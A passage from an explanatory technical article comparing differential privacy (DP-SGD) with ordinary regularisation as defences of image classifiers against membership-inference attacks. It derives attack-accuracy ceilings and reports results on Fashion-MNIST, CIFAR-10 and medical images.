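The total ε in step 6 matters because every update reveals a little more about the training data. The simplest accounting method adds up the ε values, so 1,000 updates with an ε of 0.01 each give a total of 10. Researchers can use better methods to prove a lower total for the same training run. Mokhtari, Kodeiri and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* that a change of accounting method can therefore look like a better defence.

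No calculation on the trained model can weaken the differential privacy guarantee, so the same ε applies even if an attacker downloads the parameters and queries the model without limit.

### The ceiling on attack accuracy

Pure ε-differential privacy, which has δ = 0, requires that for any two datasets that differ in one record, and any set S of possible trained models,

P(training on the first gives a model in S) ≤ e^ε × P(training on the second gives a model in S)

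Take a record that is in the first dataset and not in the second, and let S be all the models that would lead the attacker to answer "member". If FPR is the false-positive rate and FNR is the chance of missing a member, then

1 − FNR ≤ e^ε × FPR

Swapping the datasets and using the models that lead to the answer "non-member" gives

1 − FPR ≤ e^ε × FNR

Adding the two lines and rearranging gives FNR + FPR ≥ 2 ÷ (1 + e^ε). Attack accuracy is 1 − (FNR + FPR) ÷ 2, so

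attack accuracy ≤ e^ε ÷ (1 + e^ε)

The first inequality also limits the true-positive rate at a low false-positive rate. The table gives both ceilings.

| ε | Highest possible attack accuracy | Highest possible true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 53.7% | 0.12% |
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.74% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 2.0% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 14.8% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

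DP-SGD has a small positive δ, but at a typical value of 0.00001 this raises either ceiling by at most about 0.001 percentage points.

At ε = 5, the limit on accuracy is almost useless, but no attack can confidently identify a given member more than about 15% of the time. At ε = 8, neither limit restricts attacks much. Known attacks usually fall far below these limits, which hold for every record, however unusual, even if the attacker knows all the others. No value of λ or dropout rate guarantees such a limit.

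### DP-SGD against ordinary regularisers

Kaya and colleagues compared DP-SGD with their eight regularisers on Fashion-MNIST. The table shows DP-SGD at three noise levels and the four regularisers that beat it when each method could lower the model's accuracy by at most 5% in relative terms. The accuracies are calculated from the relative changes they report.

| Defence | Model's test accuracy | Loss-threshold attack accuracy | Ceiling for any attack |
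|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6% | 54.8% | None |
| Distillation | 89.9% | 50.2% | None |
| Random cropping | 89.8% | 50.4% | None |
| Spatial dropout | 90.2% | 50.6% | None |
| Dropout | 90.3% | 50.7% | None |
| DP-SGD, ε about 3,000 | 88.8% | 50.8% | 100% |
| DP-SGD, ε about 200 | 87.6% | 50.5% | 100% |
| DP-SGD, ε about 0.15 | 77.1% | 50.4% | 53.7% |

Even with ε at about 0.15, DP-SGD reduced the attacker's advantage by 92.7% and the model's accuracy by 16.7%. Distillation reduced the advantage more, by 94.8%, and accuracy by only 2.9%. Based on these results, Kaya and colleagues call regularisation the more practical defence against known attacks.

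The ranking among the defended models is uncertain, though. Fashion-MNIST has 10,000 test images, so a balanced test has at most 20,000 and a standard error of about 0.35 percentage points. Distillation's lead over the strictest DP-SGD model is smaller than that, but the difference in model accuracy is much clearer.

The results don't show that regularisation protects better than differential privacy, because most of the comparison is between methods with no meaningful guarantee, including differential privacy at an ε of 200 or 3,000. At an ε of 0.15, differential privacy gives a strong guarantee that no attack on any record can be more than about 53.7% accurate, which is lower than the average accuracy of a simple attack on the undefended model. Attacks on the distilled model were 50.2% accurate, but distillation doesn't guarantee a limit for other attacks or for individual records.

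Kaya and colleagues' measurements of the distance gap between training and unseen images on the same models support this. With ε between about 2 and 200, the loss-threshold attack's advantage was only about 1%, but a large gap remained. With ε between 0.15 and 2, the attack's advantage stayed about the same but the gap shrank, so the stricter guarantee had removed some evidence of membership that the attack could not detect.

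Some regularisers also removed most of that trace. Strong weight decay left a gap of only 1.1% and reduced the model's accuracy by 9.1%, so it may have been a better trade-off on this easy dataset, although the gap is only an average.

Lomurno and Matteucci reached a similar result on CIFAR-10, where DP-SGD gave the attacker slightly less but cost far more.

| Training method | Test accuracy | Attack AUC | Training time |
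|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 66.4% | 0.689 | 73 seconds |
| L2 and dropout | 64.8% | 0.551 | 70 seconds |
| DP-SGD, ε = 8 | 53.6% | 0.536 | 2,897 seconds |
| DP-SGD, ε = 2 | 51.8% | 0.527 | 3,030 seconds |

They suggest replacing DP-SGD with regularisation when training time and accuracy matter most, but the two attacks they used were simple. DP-SGD's extra training time comes largely from handling records separately and depends on the software and settings.

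### What differential privacy costs now

Models trained from scratch with differential privacy still lose a great deal of accuracy. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) lists 56.4%, from 2022, as the best DP-SGD result for CIFAR-10 at ε = 1. The paper's own method reached 82.96% at the same ε, but it protects only the photographs and not their labels. It would therefore be a poor choice for a hospital whose labels are diagnoses.

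Mokhtari and colleagues measured the loss in diagnostic performance on medical images. The AUC in this table measures how well the model diagnoses disease, not how well an attack works, so higher is better. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance.

| Images and training method | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 8 | No privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retinas, from scratch | 55.5% | 56.5% | 57.7% | 62.0% |
| Retinas, pretrained on ImageNet | 69.3% | 79.2% | 80.8% | 83.6% |
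| Chest X-rays, from scratch | 76.9% | 77.8% | 78.7% | 87.3% |
| Chest X-rays, pretrained on ImageNet | 78.5% | 79.4% | 82.6% | 87.6% |
| Chest X-rays, small network on top of a fixed pretrained model | 80.6% | 81.8% | 82.3% | 82.3% |

The last row shows that adding privacy protection can reduce performance very little when a developer trains only a small network on top of a large public model. Without privacy protection, though, that model performs worse than one trained in full on the X-rays. The privacy guarantee also covers only the medical images, not the pretraining data.

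Privacy defences can reduce accuracy more for some records than for others. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) reports that DP-SGD harms accuracy more on long-tailed data, where many patterns are rare, even within a single class. Clipping and noise make it hard for a model to learn from a few unusual records. Patients with rare conditions may therefore gain the most privacy but receive the least accurate predictions. Recurrent networks may also be affected more, since they lost more performance than feed-forward networks in Yang and colleagues' tests of noise-based defences.

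### Combining DP-SGD with regularisation

Developers can add most ordinary regularisers to DP-SGD without increasing ε. An L2 penalty depends only on the parameters, which the noise already protects. Dropout and data augmentation change a record's gradient before clipping, so the record's influence stays within the same limit. Batch normalisation, a common way to stabilise training, cannot be added this way because it mixes information from all the records in a batch.

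Whether these additions improve accuracy depends on the data. According to Mokhtari and colleagues, earlier researchers raised the accuracy of private CIFAR-10 models from 50.8% to 79.7% by combining techniques such as training on several altered copies of each photograph. Mokhtari's team had mixed results with the same sequence on medical images at ε = 3. Altered copies generally helped a little on chest X-rays but not on retinal images. For one convolutional network, all the steps after normalisation together raised the AUC from 81.0% to 82.2% on X-rays and from 66.4% to 66.7% on retinal images.

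The gains may be small partly because DP-SGD already regularises the model. Mokhtari and colleagues had to stop training their non-private models early because of overfitting, but saw no overfitting in the private ones. A further penalty would then have less overfitting to correct and could make underfitting worse.

In a small experiment in *Differential Privacy* (2025), however, a small network trained to tell hot dogs from other images was 56.2% accurate with DP-SGD at ε = 8 and 61.4% accurate with a variant that used explicit regularisation. The variant was also more accurate than ordinary training, which suggests that the original network was poorly suited to the task. The result is therefore weak evidence about larger models.

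Early stopping affects the privacy guarantee itself, because each update adds to the total ε. At a fixed noise level, training for fewer epochs therefore gives a lower ceiling on attack accuracy. Alternatively, the developer can keep the same ε and use less noise in each remaining update. The best stopping point then depends on whether the model gains more from additional updates or from less noisy ones.
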